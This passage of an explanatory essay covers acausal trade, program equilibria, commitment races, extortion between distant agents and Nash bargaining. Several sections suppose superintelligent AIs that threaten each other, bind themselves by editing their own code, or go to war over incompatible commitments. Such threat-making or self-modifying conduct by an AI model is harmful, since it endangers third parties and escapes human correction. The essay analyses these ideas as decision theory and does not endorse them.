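The next thing to check is that the other player has no reason to submit something less cooperative. Suppose Bob submits the ε-grounded program, as it is known, and Alice submits one that cooperates with it with probability *q*. Bob's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulation of Alice's, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Alice also keeps *c* whenever her program defects, so her expected payoff is

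*b*[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] + *c*(1 − *q*) = ε*b* + *c* + *q*[(1 − ε)*b* − *c*].

This increases with *q* when (1 − ε)*b* > *c*, so Alice then does best by always cooperating. For example, if *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and ε is 0.05, she gets 3 by always cooperating and 1.15 by always defecting. With these values of *b* and *c*, cooperation is the best reply for any ε below 2/3.

Alice can't do better with a program that cooperates when Bob's program simulates it but defects in the real game, because the simulated and real runs have the same code and input, so her program can't distinguish them. A distant agent with only a rough model of its partner would have a weaker guarantee against such defection, since the partner might notice some difference between the model's situation and its own.

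Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded program can be exploited a little. A program that always defects against it receives *b* with probability ε. Making ε smaller reduces this loss but increases the average number of runs, which is 1,000 when ε is 0.001.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies what the other player did in the previous round. In the program, simulations take the place of earlier rounds. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game in a similar way.

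With more than two players, the number of simulations this method requires can grow exponentially. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. They call the result a "hydra of simulations". If ε is 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, so the tenth generation contains about 600 on average.

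Simulation works even on programs that nobody understands. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run the network to get its output.

The two methods are also compatible. Oesterheld finds in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that FairBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it would then cooperate too. A proof of its cooperation would therefore make that cooperation true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

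Neither method settles which deal two agents should make when several would benefit both. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to, and most games have many such outcomes. Barasz and colleagues leave open how programs like theirs should choose between several good outcomes. They add that three agents dividing a fixed prize by majority vote would have much more trouble agreeing than two agents in a prisoner's dilemma.

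### Finding a partner out of reach

In a program game, each program receives the other's code, but agents in distant parts of the universe have to work out for themselves that a suitable partner might exist, what it wants and how it makes decisions. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in some detail how they might do this.

Bostrom is concerned that people may build a superintelligent AI before they know how to give it good values. As a fallback, he suggests giving it a goal that would lead it to trade with AIs elsewhere, some of which might have values friendlier to humans. For example, the AI might want there to be at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about as large as the part of the universe we can observe. A cookie is something that takes very few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte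 data file. Our AI can't make cookies in other Hubble volumes, but alien AIs there can, and in return our AI would let them influence what it does here. Bostrom calls this kind of goal "porous" because, like a sponge, it covers a large volume but leaves most of the space free for other uses.

An alien AI that wants to trade has to predict that an AI like ours exists and guess which cookie it wants, so the recipe should be easy for a superintelligence to guess. But it should be hard for a civilization at our own level to discover, since that civilization might make the cookie without being able to offer much in return. The recipe should also be easy for humans to program, and other AIs should be unlikely to make the cookie by accident.

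The alien AI only has to narrow down the possible recipes, because a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different cookies if each takes no more resources to make than a floppy disk. Our AI's designers could help by choosing a recipe that stands out to anyone who thinks carefully about the problem. The alien AI can then know much less about our AI than its source code would reveal, but it must still predict that our AI will give something in return.

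Even a weak interest in cookies could lead our AI to give up a lot for them. Bostrom suggests a formula in which the value our AI places on its main goal would rise by 10% if every alien AI made a cookie, and by 0.1% if 1% of them did. Suppose the main goal is to make paperclips, and our AI controls 100 billion galaxies it could turn into paperclips. It would then give up as many as 100 million of them to get 1% of alien AIs to make cookies. (Bostrom puts this at a billion, ten times what his formula implies.) Most of the benefit might never reach humans, but if the alien AIs capture 1% of those galaxies, 1% of these AIs have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the influence within that group, about 100 galaxies would still go to human benefit.

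Our AI also needs to choose which AIs to trade with. If it counted the fraction of all alien AIs that made cookies, an alien AI could gain influence by creating many copies of itself. Bostrom therefore suggests counting only AIs that no other AI created. Designers could also favour AIs whose origins suggest friendlier values. These might include AIs that began as emulations of biological brains, if there is reason to think they are more humane.

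Choosing partners by their similarity to us is harder than it seems. Suppose the cookie were a file containing the human genome, so that only AIs from human-like civilizations would know how to make it. In a small universe, probably no other civilization would share our genome, so nobody else could make the cookie. In a very large universe, some would, but there would also be AIs looking for almost every other possible genome. An AI of any origin could then make a cookie from almost any genome and expect some other AI to be looking for it.

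Large numbers cause other problems too. If too many alien AIs make cookies for the same buyer, each receives so little influence that it barely makes up for the resources used to make a cookie. Bostrom suggests that our AI care only about a limited number of the closest AIs. If there are also many buyers, alien AIs might make our AI's favourite cookie for someone else, and our AI would have no reason to give them influence in return. He suggests that a cookie should count only if the alien AI made it specifically to trade with ours. One test is whether there is one more cookie of that type than if our AI had wanted a different type. The reducer's trade with the art lover had the same requirement, since her help had to depend on the reducer's policy.

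Nobody has shown that distant agents could meet these conditions. Bostrom's proposal requires acausal trade to lead to a generally cooperative outcome, and the cookie recipe does nothing to ensure this.

### Arguments instead of simulations

In stories about acausal trade, our civilization often simulates an alien civilization that is simulating ours, and the two reach an agreement within the nested simulations. Critch thinks this is inefficient. He would have each civilization write an argument or a formal proof about the other, because an argument can refer to itself without running nested copies of itself.

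FairBot's proof is one example, and Critch recommends a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Suppose an agent will do X if it can prove statement T: "if X is provable, then X happens".

1. If X happens, T is true, because its conclusion holds. This is simple logic, so any proof of X can be extended into a proof of T.
2. If X is provable, then T is provable too, and the agent does X. So if X is provable, X happens.
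3. That is what T says, so we have proved T, and the agent does X.

Two agents can use this to cooperate by letting X stand for both of them cooperating. Each only has to verify that a proof of their cooperation would lead both to cooperate. Neither has to simulate the other's thoughts about its own thoughts.

Critch also doubts that looking for trading partners one at a time is efficient. A civilization could instead ask what a wide range of others would value or agree to, and act on that, so that many of them would have reason to reward it. He sees moral philosophy as a rough version of this, since it consists largely of written arguments about what anyone who reflected on the matter would endorse. On this view, humans could start doing this without the computing power to simulate anyone.

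Arguments have the greatest advantage over simulations when there are many possible partners, because the number of simulations needed multiplies. With only two agents, the ε-grounded program avoids the regress, though simulating an entire civilization 20 times would take an enormous amount of computation. But proofs require a partner simple or orderly enough to reason about. If a distant civilization is as hard to interpret as a large neural network, an informal argument about what it would agree to may be little more than a guess, and its cooperation may not depend on ours.

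### What a trader needs to know and check

An acausal trader relies on information about how its partner's choice varies with the trader's own policy. The better it models this, the more safely it can carry out its side of the trade. Learning what others have chosen, by contrast, undermines evidential cooperation.

However, once FairBot has proved that its opponent will cooperate, it could apparently gain by defecting. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so causal decision theory seems to favour printing D. But a program that did so would not be FairBot, and its opponent, having read its code, would never have found a proof that it cooperates. A trader can benefit only if it is disposed to cooperate even after predicting its partner's help.

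This gives a trader a reason to be easy to understand, which an evidential cooperator does not have. If its partner can't work out what it will do, the partner has no reason to cooperate, however sincere the trader is. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* suggests that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their workings legible and at making complex conditional commitments. Being easy to understand can also make an agent easier to threaten.

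Unlike an evidential cooperator, a trader also has to check that its partner will comply, because the partner may reason differently and may have found a way to look cooperative while doing very little. The trader will never see the result, so it has to check in advance, using its model of the partner. For example, the art lover's policy might be to relieve only the misery that is easiest to relieve, or to pretend to cooperate with anyone who seems to be simulating her. The reducer's model has to be detailed enough to reveal such a policy.

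A program that can read its opponent's source code can check it completely, because that code determines what the opponent does. Barasz and colleagues consider this perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting. They deny that their results have direct implications for humans, whose ability to read one another is only faintly similar, and they think applying the results to governments or corporations would not be straightforward either. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld likewise says that he may have a vague model of how someone else's brain works but has no source code to run.

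## Which forms of cooperation are open to threats?

An acausal trader helps another agent only if its model predicts that the other will help in return. An agent could use the same kind of policy for extortion by arranging to do harm whenever its model predicts a refusal.

A threat is a commitment to do something bad for both oneself and the target unless the target complies. Someone who makes a threat would therefore rather not carry it out. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings, in which someone announces an act that would be worse for the other person but not for themselves.

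### What makes a threat pay

Suppose a distant agent wants the art lover to use some of her resources for its goals, and commits to destroying the art on its own planet unless she does. If she complies, she loses 3 units and the threatener gains 3. If the threatener destroys the art, it loses 1 unit and she loses 10, since she cares about art wherever it is. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

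| | Art lover complies | Art lover doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatens** | 3, −3 | −1, −10 |
| **Doesn't threaten** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If the art lover would have spent the resources on its goals anyway, the threatener gains nothing by threatening her. If she won't do so in either case, it loses 1. Let *s* be the probability that she complies if it threatens her, and *s*₀ the probability that she does the same thing if it doesn't. Threatening is better when

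3(*s* − *s*₀) > 1 − *s*.

The threat can be worth making only if her compliance depends on it, because the left side is zero when *s* and *s*₀ are equal. If she would never comply unprompted, *s* must be above 1/4.

An extortionist on Earth can tell the target about the threat. Without contact, the art lover can respond to a threat only if she predicts it, and the threatener can find out whether she complied only by predicting her. Suppose the threatener always predicts her correctly, and she complies exactly when she predicts a threat. If her predictions are right with probability *r*, then *s* = *r* and *s*₀ = 1 − *r*, so the threatener gains by threatening when *r* is above 4/7 (about 57%). Models accurate enough for trade may therefore also be accurate enough for extortion.

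Extortion can be hard to tell apart from fair trade. If the threatener had always planned to clear away the art for its own purposes, its demand would look more like an offer to preserve the art for a fee. Treutlein, citing work by Stuart Armstrong, notes that the distinction depends on what one takes to be the default outcome.

### The race to commit first

If an agent gives in to credible threats, others can gain by committing to threats before it commits to refusing them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could lead agents to make commitments too early. His concern is agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, even if someone created them maliciously. He calls such agents "bullies" because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because giving in usually has the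 best consequences once they have been threatened.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. But if both do this at the same moment, both crash.

Kokotajlo explains that "first" in these races refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. An agent that works out a distant agent's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, whether the distant agent made that commitment a billion years ago or won't make it for another billion. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the others, when it knows too little to choose its commitments well, even though all of them would do better if they learned more before committing.

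Even commitments that seem purely defensive can lead to conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division of gains. Each regards the other's idea of a fair share as bullying, so they go to war when they meet.

One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight destructive wars over them. Kokotajlo replies that reputation restrains people and that they find it hard to bind themselves. An AI could bind itself by editing its own code, and agents whose thoughts others can read could not bluff but would easily be believed. He was not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but in 2020 he added a note calling them one of the most important things to think about.

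### Refusing to give in

A natural defence against threats is to become an agent that ignores them. Parfit imagines living on a desert island with someone who always carries out threats and uses a bomb to force him to work. Each can see what the other is disposed to do. If Parfit makes himself ignore all threats, his captor gains nothing by threatening him, so he is free. But one day the captor forgets that Parfit has changed and threatens to blow up the island unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and both die.

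Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but not rational to act on it when the bomb was about to go off. An updateless agent would disagree with the second claim, since it acts on the policy that looked best beforehand. Both would accept that the policy harms the agent whenever someone makes the threat anyway.

In response to Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed sometimes giving in. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree how to split it, and one commits to accepting no less than $6. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share. If they demanded $9, he would agree slightly less than 5/9 of the time. But against someone who has already committed to $6, he gets about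 $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he could have had by giving in, and about one time in six they both get nothing.

Critics in the same discussion answered that the other side may not be responding to his incentives. It may have committed early to its own idea of fairness, for fear of losing bargaining power, and may even have resolved to punish people with a different one. Each side would then be trying to train the other. A policy of refusing threats prevents anyone from profiting by them, but it doesn't prevent harm from someone who has committed to carrying them out. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid this conflict, but he admits that he can't derive the solution from first principles.

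Another defence is to avoid learning about threats. A driver in a game of chicken who puts on a blindfold can't react to the other driver's missing steering wheel. But the other driver can still see the blindfold, so putting it on is also a commitment, and two blindfolded drivers can crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could easily resist the influence of the other side's commitments by not simulating that side until it had made its own. Within days, the author withdrew the claim that this was enough. The remaining proposal, which the author thinks might still work, is meant to stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

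### Why evidential cooperation provides no leverage

In basic ECL, nobody's help depends on predicting the agent they are helping. The suffering reducer and the art lover have no models of each other, so if the reducer decided to threaten the art lover, she could not know about it, and the threat could not make her comply.

The reducer's decision might still be evidence about other agents. If it makes threats, it should expect agents who reason similarly to make threats too, but this gives it no reason to think that anyone will give in. It would also have to sacrifice something to carry out its threat.

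This probably explains Nguyen's tentative remark, in the discussion below the post with Aldred, that commitment races don't seem to make much sense within ECL alone. Nguyen wondered where the difference comes from. An early commitment wins a race because others learn of it and adapt. In ECL, nobody adapts to anyone's commitment, so being first gives no advantage.

Agents practising ECL may still have a reason to commit early. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that an agent's influence over others may decline over time, much as the player at the post office lost influence by learning what the others would do. But an agent that commits early to cooperating has evidence that similar agents are committing early too, which benefits all of them, and it does not gain at the expense of those who commit later.

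### Threats in the choice of a compromise

Similar agents have to settle on one compromise among many, even if nobody negotiates. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem, in which the chosen compromise depends on what each agent would get without a deal. An agent can then get a better deal by making the no-deal outcome worse for the other.

Treutlein's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has an extra option. Call the players Rosa and Colin, with Rosa's payoff first.

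| | Colin cooperates | Colin defects | Colin punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rosa cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Rosa defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for choosing a deal, is the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over the no-deal outcome. If both players would defect without a deal, the solution is mutual cooperation, and each player gains 1.

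Now suppose that without a deal Colin would punish Rosa, leaving her with −3 and himself with 2. That is 6 less for her and 1 less for him than under mutual defection. Measured from this new starting point, mutual cooperation gives Rosa a gain of 7 and Colin a gain of 2, with a product of 14. If Rosa instead always cooperates while Colin defects three-quarters of the time, they get 2.5 and 4.75 on average. Their gains are then 5.5 and 2.75, with a product of about 15.1. The formula therefore selects this deal, although Rosa would get 3 rather than 2.5 if both of them defected.

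Treutlein proves that even a compromise reached in this way can be a dependency equilibrium, so a consistent set of beliefs about what everyone does could support it. The mathematics of ECL therefore doesn't rule out coercion. But Colin can't announce or demonstrate that he would punish Rosa. His threat affects the deal only if she expects agents like him to punish and accepts this as the starting point for working out a fair compromise.

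Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to bargain from a starting point set by threats, and that threats are probably even less relevant to ECL than to ordinary bargaining. The right starting point is still an open question, because starting from mutual defection also causes problems when three or more players can form coalitions. Until it is settled, agents practising ECL could disagree about what counts as a fair compromise, like the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example. They would lose some of the gains from cooperating but would have no reason to punish each other for disagreeing.

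### XOR blackmail

A different kind of extortion works on people who follow EDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

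- she has no termites and will pay
- she has termites and will not pay.

The case is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites. An evidentialist expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Soares and Levinstein regard this as a fatal counterexample to EDT.

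We can see the cost by comparing policies before any letter arrives. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Homeowners who would refuse to pay lose an average of $10,000, all of it to termites. Those who would pay have termites just as often, but they also receive the letter and pay whenever their house has no termites, so they lose an average of $10,990.

In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. It also isn't a threat by the definition above, since the predictor did not cause the termites and does nothing harmful if the homeowner refuses. The predictor is closer to selling her good news, because paying is evidence that she has no termites.

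Evidentialists can reply to the gum-chewing case that the urge to chew already provides the evidence. Soares and Levinstein chose the termite case partly because it doesn't allow this reply.

However, cooperating with a near-copy does not commit an agent to paying the predictor. Soares and Levinstein support functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. A near-copy runs almost the same procedure, so the theory recommends cooperating. Whether there are termites does not depend on the procedure, so the theory recommends refusing to pay. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) similarly argues that EDT is flawed, but that Newcomb's problem does not show this, because some rival theories give the same answer.

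An updateless evidentialist would also refuse, because they would have compared the two policies before the letter came. XOR blackmail therefore works on people who follow EDT without being updateless, whether or not they have heard of ECL. It also requires a letter, which a distant agent can't send.

### When similarity is a reason not to threaten

An agent that could make effective threats might refrain because its choice is evidence of what similar agents do. If it threatens weaker agents, similar agents who are stronger may be threatening it.

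Suppose targets give in 80% of the time, with the payoffs from the art lover's case. A threat is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 to the threatener on average, and costs the target 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. Let *p* be the probability that some stronger agent, who reasons similarly, is in a position to threaten the threatener. Let Δ be how much more likely that agent is to do so if the threatener makes its own threat. The threatener does better to refrain when

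4.4*p*Δ > 2.2, or *p*Δ > 0.5.

This requires strong correlation, a good chance of being a target, and threats that are wasteful. The argument therefore weakens as targets give in more often. If they always gave in, each threat would only move 3 units from one agent to another, and even a perfectly correlated agent would have no evidential reason to refrain.

It fails completely for an agent that knows nobody can threaten it, because *p* is then zero. A civilization that becomes certain it is the strongest is in the same position as the first player on the donation ladder, who had no reason to donate.

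An agent can also be safe because of what it values. If it cares only about its own planet, distant agents can't harm it, but they can't give it anything either, so it has no reason to threaten them. An agent that others can easily benefit but can hardly harm is more worrying. Bostrom's AI, which wants each region of the universe to contain a cookie, might be like this. A distant agent can do no worse to it than leave that agent's region without a cookie, whereas the suffering reducer could lose far more. So the AI would have less to fear from a world in which everyone makes threats.

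An updateless agent would choose its policy as if it did not yet know its strength or values, so it might refrain from making threats even after learning that it is safe. An agent that reconsiders after learning this no longer has that reason to refrain, and an agent that reasons in an entirely different way never had an evidential reason to do so.

Similarity may also slow down commitment races. A 2009 discussion of the problem noted that an agent who tries to win by thinking less should expect similar opponents to think less too. Such an agent would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel knowing that the other driver is probably doing the same.

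### Cooperators whom others can predict

Agents who practise ECL may share the universe with agents who make predictions and threats. A threatener that can model the suffering reducer cares only about whether the reducer would give in, not why the reducer cooperates with others.

A reducer that never models particular agents would not learn of a threat, so it could not respond, and a threatener that predicted this accurately would see no point in threatening it. But to help distant agents, the reducer has to study what they value, and in Finnveden's asymmetric cases it also has to think about how they reason. It could discover a threat while doing this.

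How the reducer should respond depends on its decision theory. An evidentialist who is certain that the threat is real and that refusing will trigger it gives in, to lose 3 rather than 10. An updateless agent may refuse because a policy of giving in would have attracted more threats. In ECL, the reducer's refusal is also evidence that similar targets are refusing, and with the payoffs above, threats stop being profitable once three-quarters of targets refuse. Such refusals help against threateners who predict how targets behave in general, but not against those who have committed to carrying out their threats regardless.

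Agents who cooperate through ECL have no use for threats, and ECL does not require the reducer to reward the threatener. As Oesterheld argued, an agent can safely leave out those who do not cooperate superrationally. But the threatener may still carry out its threat, either on principle or because it predicted the reducer wrongly. This would harm the reducer because it cares about what happens in places it will never see, and it needs that same concern to benefit from ECL.

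## How does it differ from moral trade and negotiated compromise?

Most compromises between people with different values require no unusual decision theory. The people meet, find terms that suit them both, and rely on trust, custom or the law to hold each other to the agreement.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a moral trade between two close friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. He eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time.

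Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more, and neither has to change the other's mind about ethics. Paul would not give up meat for the animals' sake, but he is happy to if it sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1% of her income for that cause alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

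Ord counts a deal as moral trade if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign don't qualify, even if their directors disagree about ethics, because the swap depends only on their different needs. If Victoria paid strangers to stop eating meat, Ord would call this a mixed form of moral trade, since the outcome is better according to her moral view and the strangers gain money.

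Compromise can also keep two sides from wasting money opposing each other. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that opposes a bill, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. A bystander points out that the gifts will roughly cancel out and suggests they both give to Oxfam, which they both support. Both can prefer this even if each thinks their own side uses money better. Suppose Rebecca believes her side's campaigners are twice as effective as Christopher's. His $1,000 then cancels $500 of hers, leaving her side a net gain worth $500. She should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

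### Whether the other side delivers

Someone who buys apples can look at them before paying. But Victoria isn't there when Paul has lunch, and their deal has no end date, so she has to trust that he is keeping to it. Ord calls this factual trust.

People who can meet have many ways to deal with this problem. If a deal continues indefinitely, each side can check on the other occasionally and stop if the other has stopped, so both have a reason to continue. A person who cheats may also lose the reputation they need to make other deals. The parties can put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break the deal. If the sum is large enough, even a small chance of discovery will deter cheating. Custom also helps. Ord observes that greengrocers give the right change even though customers could hardly call the police over a missing dollar.

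A go-between can remove the need for factual trust by handling both sides of the deal. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to collect donations from supporters of both parties and send the matching amounts to charities. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

Victoria also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, she gains nothing from the deal, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Contracts can't solve this, and a longer deal makes it worse, because people find it harder to predict what they would otherwise be doing years from now. The problem rarely arises in shops, since a greengrocer would not have given the vegetables away. It is greater between friends, who already want to help each other, although they may be able to trust each other's honest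 guesses.

### What changes at a distance

Distant agents can't check on one another, hold each other's deposits or damage each other's reputations. This would normally rule out a deal between consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism would tell a person to break a deal if nobody could enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm their reputation. Someone who thinks it wrong to break promises is a safer partner. Under ECL, a consequentialist who treats their own choice as evidence of what distant agents will choose can still have a reason to cooperate. Being known to keep promises is no advantage in ECL because the agents don't make any.

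Factual and counterfactual trust correspond to the two probabilities that determine evidential influence. The first is P(C|C), the chance that another agent cooperates if one does, and the second is P(C|D), the chance that it cooperates even if one doesn't. Victoria can learn more about Paul by getting to know him, whereas the suffering reducer has to estimate both probabilities from how similar agents reason.

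Ord warns that moral trade could encourage bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Nobody far away would notice if he did start, or if an evidential cooperator only pretended to help.

Distant agents can waste resources on opposing efforts, much as Rebecca and Christopher nearly did. If an agent campaigns for its own values, this is evidence that similar agents are campaigning for theirs. Treutlein, drawing on Oesterheld, notes that these efforts could neutralize each other. Each agent has to realise this without a bystander to point it out.

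Distant agents also have fewer things to exchange. Ord describes two people who would achieve more by working together on one of their charitable projects, though each would rather work alone than join the other's. They could take turns, toss a coin, or choose one project and have its owner redirect some donations to the other person's favourite charity. Distant agents can't make payments or watch the same coin toss. They can only change what happens in their own regions, which benefits other agents only if those agents care about what happens there. Paul's vegetarian lunches help distant agents who want animals everywhere to suffer less, but nobody here can help those who want to eat ice cream themselves, an example from Nguyen and Aldred.

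Nguyen and Aldred say that ECL is "kind of" a moral trade across the multiverse. This is true if an agent's morality just means whatever the agent values. But suppose some distant agents want our part of the universe to contain lots of green triangles because they think that would be funny. If they meet the conditions for cooperation, ECL gives us a reason to make green triangles, and Nguyen and Aldred think it would be a stretch to call this a moral trade.

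Ord's mixed category might cover this case if we were acting on a moral view ourselves, since he allows one side's gain to be non-moral. A bigger difference is that distant agents never make an agreement, while Nguyen and Aldred define moral trade as a process in which parties agree on what to do or exchange.

### Setting terms without talks

Victoria and Paul could have agreed on 2% of her income, or on allowing meat at weekends. Distant agents must also choose among possible compromises, but they can't discuss them.

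Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by an agent's values, and the weights determine how much each agent's numbers count. He wants weights that would give every cooperator the same gains from compromise.

In an example from Treutlein, Alice and Bob live in separate regions, and each cares about what happens in both. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Every unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Spending *x* units on Bob's goal in one region is worth √(2*x*) to him, so each extra unit there adds less. The fifth unit Bob spends on his own goal adds only 0.33, while the first unit Alice spends on it adds 1.41. Both can gain if Alice spends a little on Bob's goal and Bob spends much of his budget on hers.

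| | Alice spends on Bob's goal | Bob spends on his own goal | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No compromise** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| **Sum with equal weights** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.84 |

Alice and Bob waste resources unless they use the same weights. Suppose Alice gave Bob's goal less weight than he did, so that she spent 0.5 on it and he spent 3.19. Alice would still get 11.3, but Bob would get 3.53 instead of the 3.84 he gets when they each spend 1.85. Treutlein proves that whenever values add up across regions and the trade-offs each agent faces vary smoothly, cooperators who use different weights could make someone better off at nobody's expense.

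They also need the right weights. If they just add their utilities, Bob gets 2, which is less than he could get alone. The result is arbitrary too, since measuring Bob's utility in units a tenth of the size would make it count ten times as much.

According to Treutlein, Oesterheld suggests scaling the agents' utility functions so that they all have the same variance, or spread of values. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had refused to take part. In one example, two players' utility functions already have the same variance, so under this method they maximise the total. This requires one player to give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. The other player gives nothing in return, because its only alternative would harm them both. Treutlein therefore prefers to choose an outcome that benefits everyone and derive the utility functions' weights from it.

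### The Nash bargaining solution as a focal point

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is an outcome of this kind. For Alice and Bob, finding it means maximising the product of their gains,

(Alice's value − 10) × (Bob's value − 3.16).

The best deal is for each to spend 1.85 on Bob's goal. Alice then gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, for a product of about 0.89. If they each spent 1.5 instead, Alice would gain 2 and Bob would gain 0.30, for a product of only about 0.60. Changing Bob's units would multiply every product by the same number, so it would not change which deal is best.

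The same deal maximises a weighted sum in which one unit of Bob's utility counts as much as 1.92 units of Alice's. On that scale, Bob's gain of 0.68 counts as 1.31, the same as Alice's gain. The Nash solution is therefore one way to meet Oesterheld's requirement of equal gains.

Treutlein thinks that distant agents might all arrive at the Nash solution because it is a focal point, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. The solution follows from a few plausible conditions:

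- nobody loses by taking part
- no further gain is possible without making someone worse off
- the units of measurement and the names of the parties make no difference
- removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

Economists have also derived the Nash solution from a model in which two bargainers take turns making offers, with a small chance after each rejection that the talks will collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution.

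The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the main alternative to the Nash solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein finds this less suitable when several parties share a goal. Suppose two players share one goal, a third has another, and they have 1 unit of gains to divide between the two goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, while the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal.

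Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches consistently found over ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, but admits this may be because Nash was famous and his solution came first. An idea's popularity among human economists is weak evidence about what distant civilizations would find obvious. A better reason to expect them to think of the Nash solution is that multiplying the gains together is simple.

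### Beliefs that support a deal

Even if the Nash solution is an obvious choice, Alice has a reason to follow it only if her following it is evidence that Bob will too. Beliefs of this kind can form a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action with the best expected result, counting the action itself as evidence of what the other will do.

Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that if either follows the Nash solution, the other will too, and that if either does anything else, the other will pursue only their own goal. Alice then expects 11.3 if she cooperates and at most 10 if she doesn't. Bob expects 3.84 if he cooperates and at most 3.16 if he doesn't. Their beliefs therefore form a dependency equilibrium in which both cooperate.

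If Alice is certain to cooperate, however, the probability of what Bob does if she doesn't is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. To address this technical problem, Treutlein follows the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in starting from beliefs that give every action some chance, then letting the chance of actions that nobody will take shrink towards zero.

Similar beliefs could support many other deals. Alice and Bob could each spend any amount between 1.25 and 2.5 on Bob's goal, and neither would be worse off than with no deal. If each spent 1.25, Alice would get 12.5 and Bob would gain nothing, while if each spent 2.5, Bob would get 4.47 and Alice would gain nothing. So the equilibrium concept doesn't determine which deal they should expect. If Alice and Bob believed that their choices were independent, the only equilibrium would be for each to pursue their own goal.

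### Bargaining with unknown partners

Unlike Alice and Bob, distant agents don't know each other's resources and values, so Treutlein's full model is one of bargaining under incomplete information. Each agent knows its own type (its values and circumstances) but can only assign probabilities to the other agents' types.

Treutlein adapts a version of the Nash solution, by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, that gives more weight to common types. It raises each type's gain to the power of that type's probability before multiplying the gains together. Describing one type as two types with identical values and options therefore doesn't change the result.

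In one example, three-quarters of agents are of one type and a quarter are of another, and each type's goal has diminishing returns. Without a deal, the common type expects a payoff of 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. With a deal, they expect about 0.92 and 0.39. The rare type gains more in proportion (over 50%, against just over 20%) because more agents of the other type can help it.

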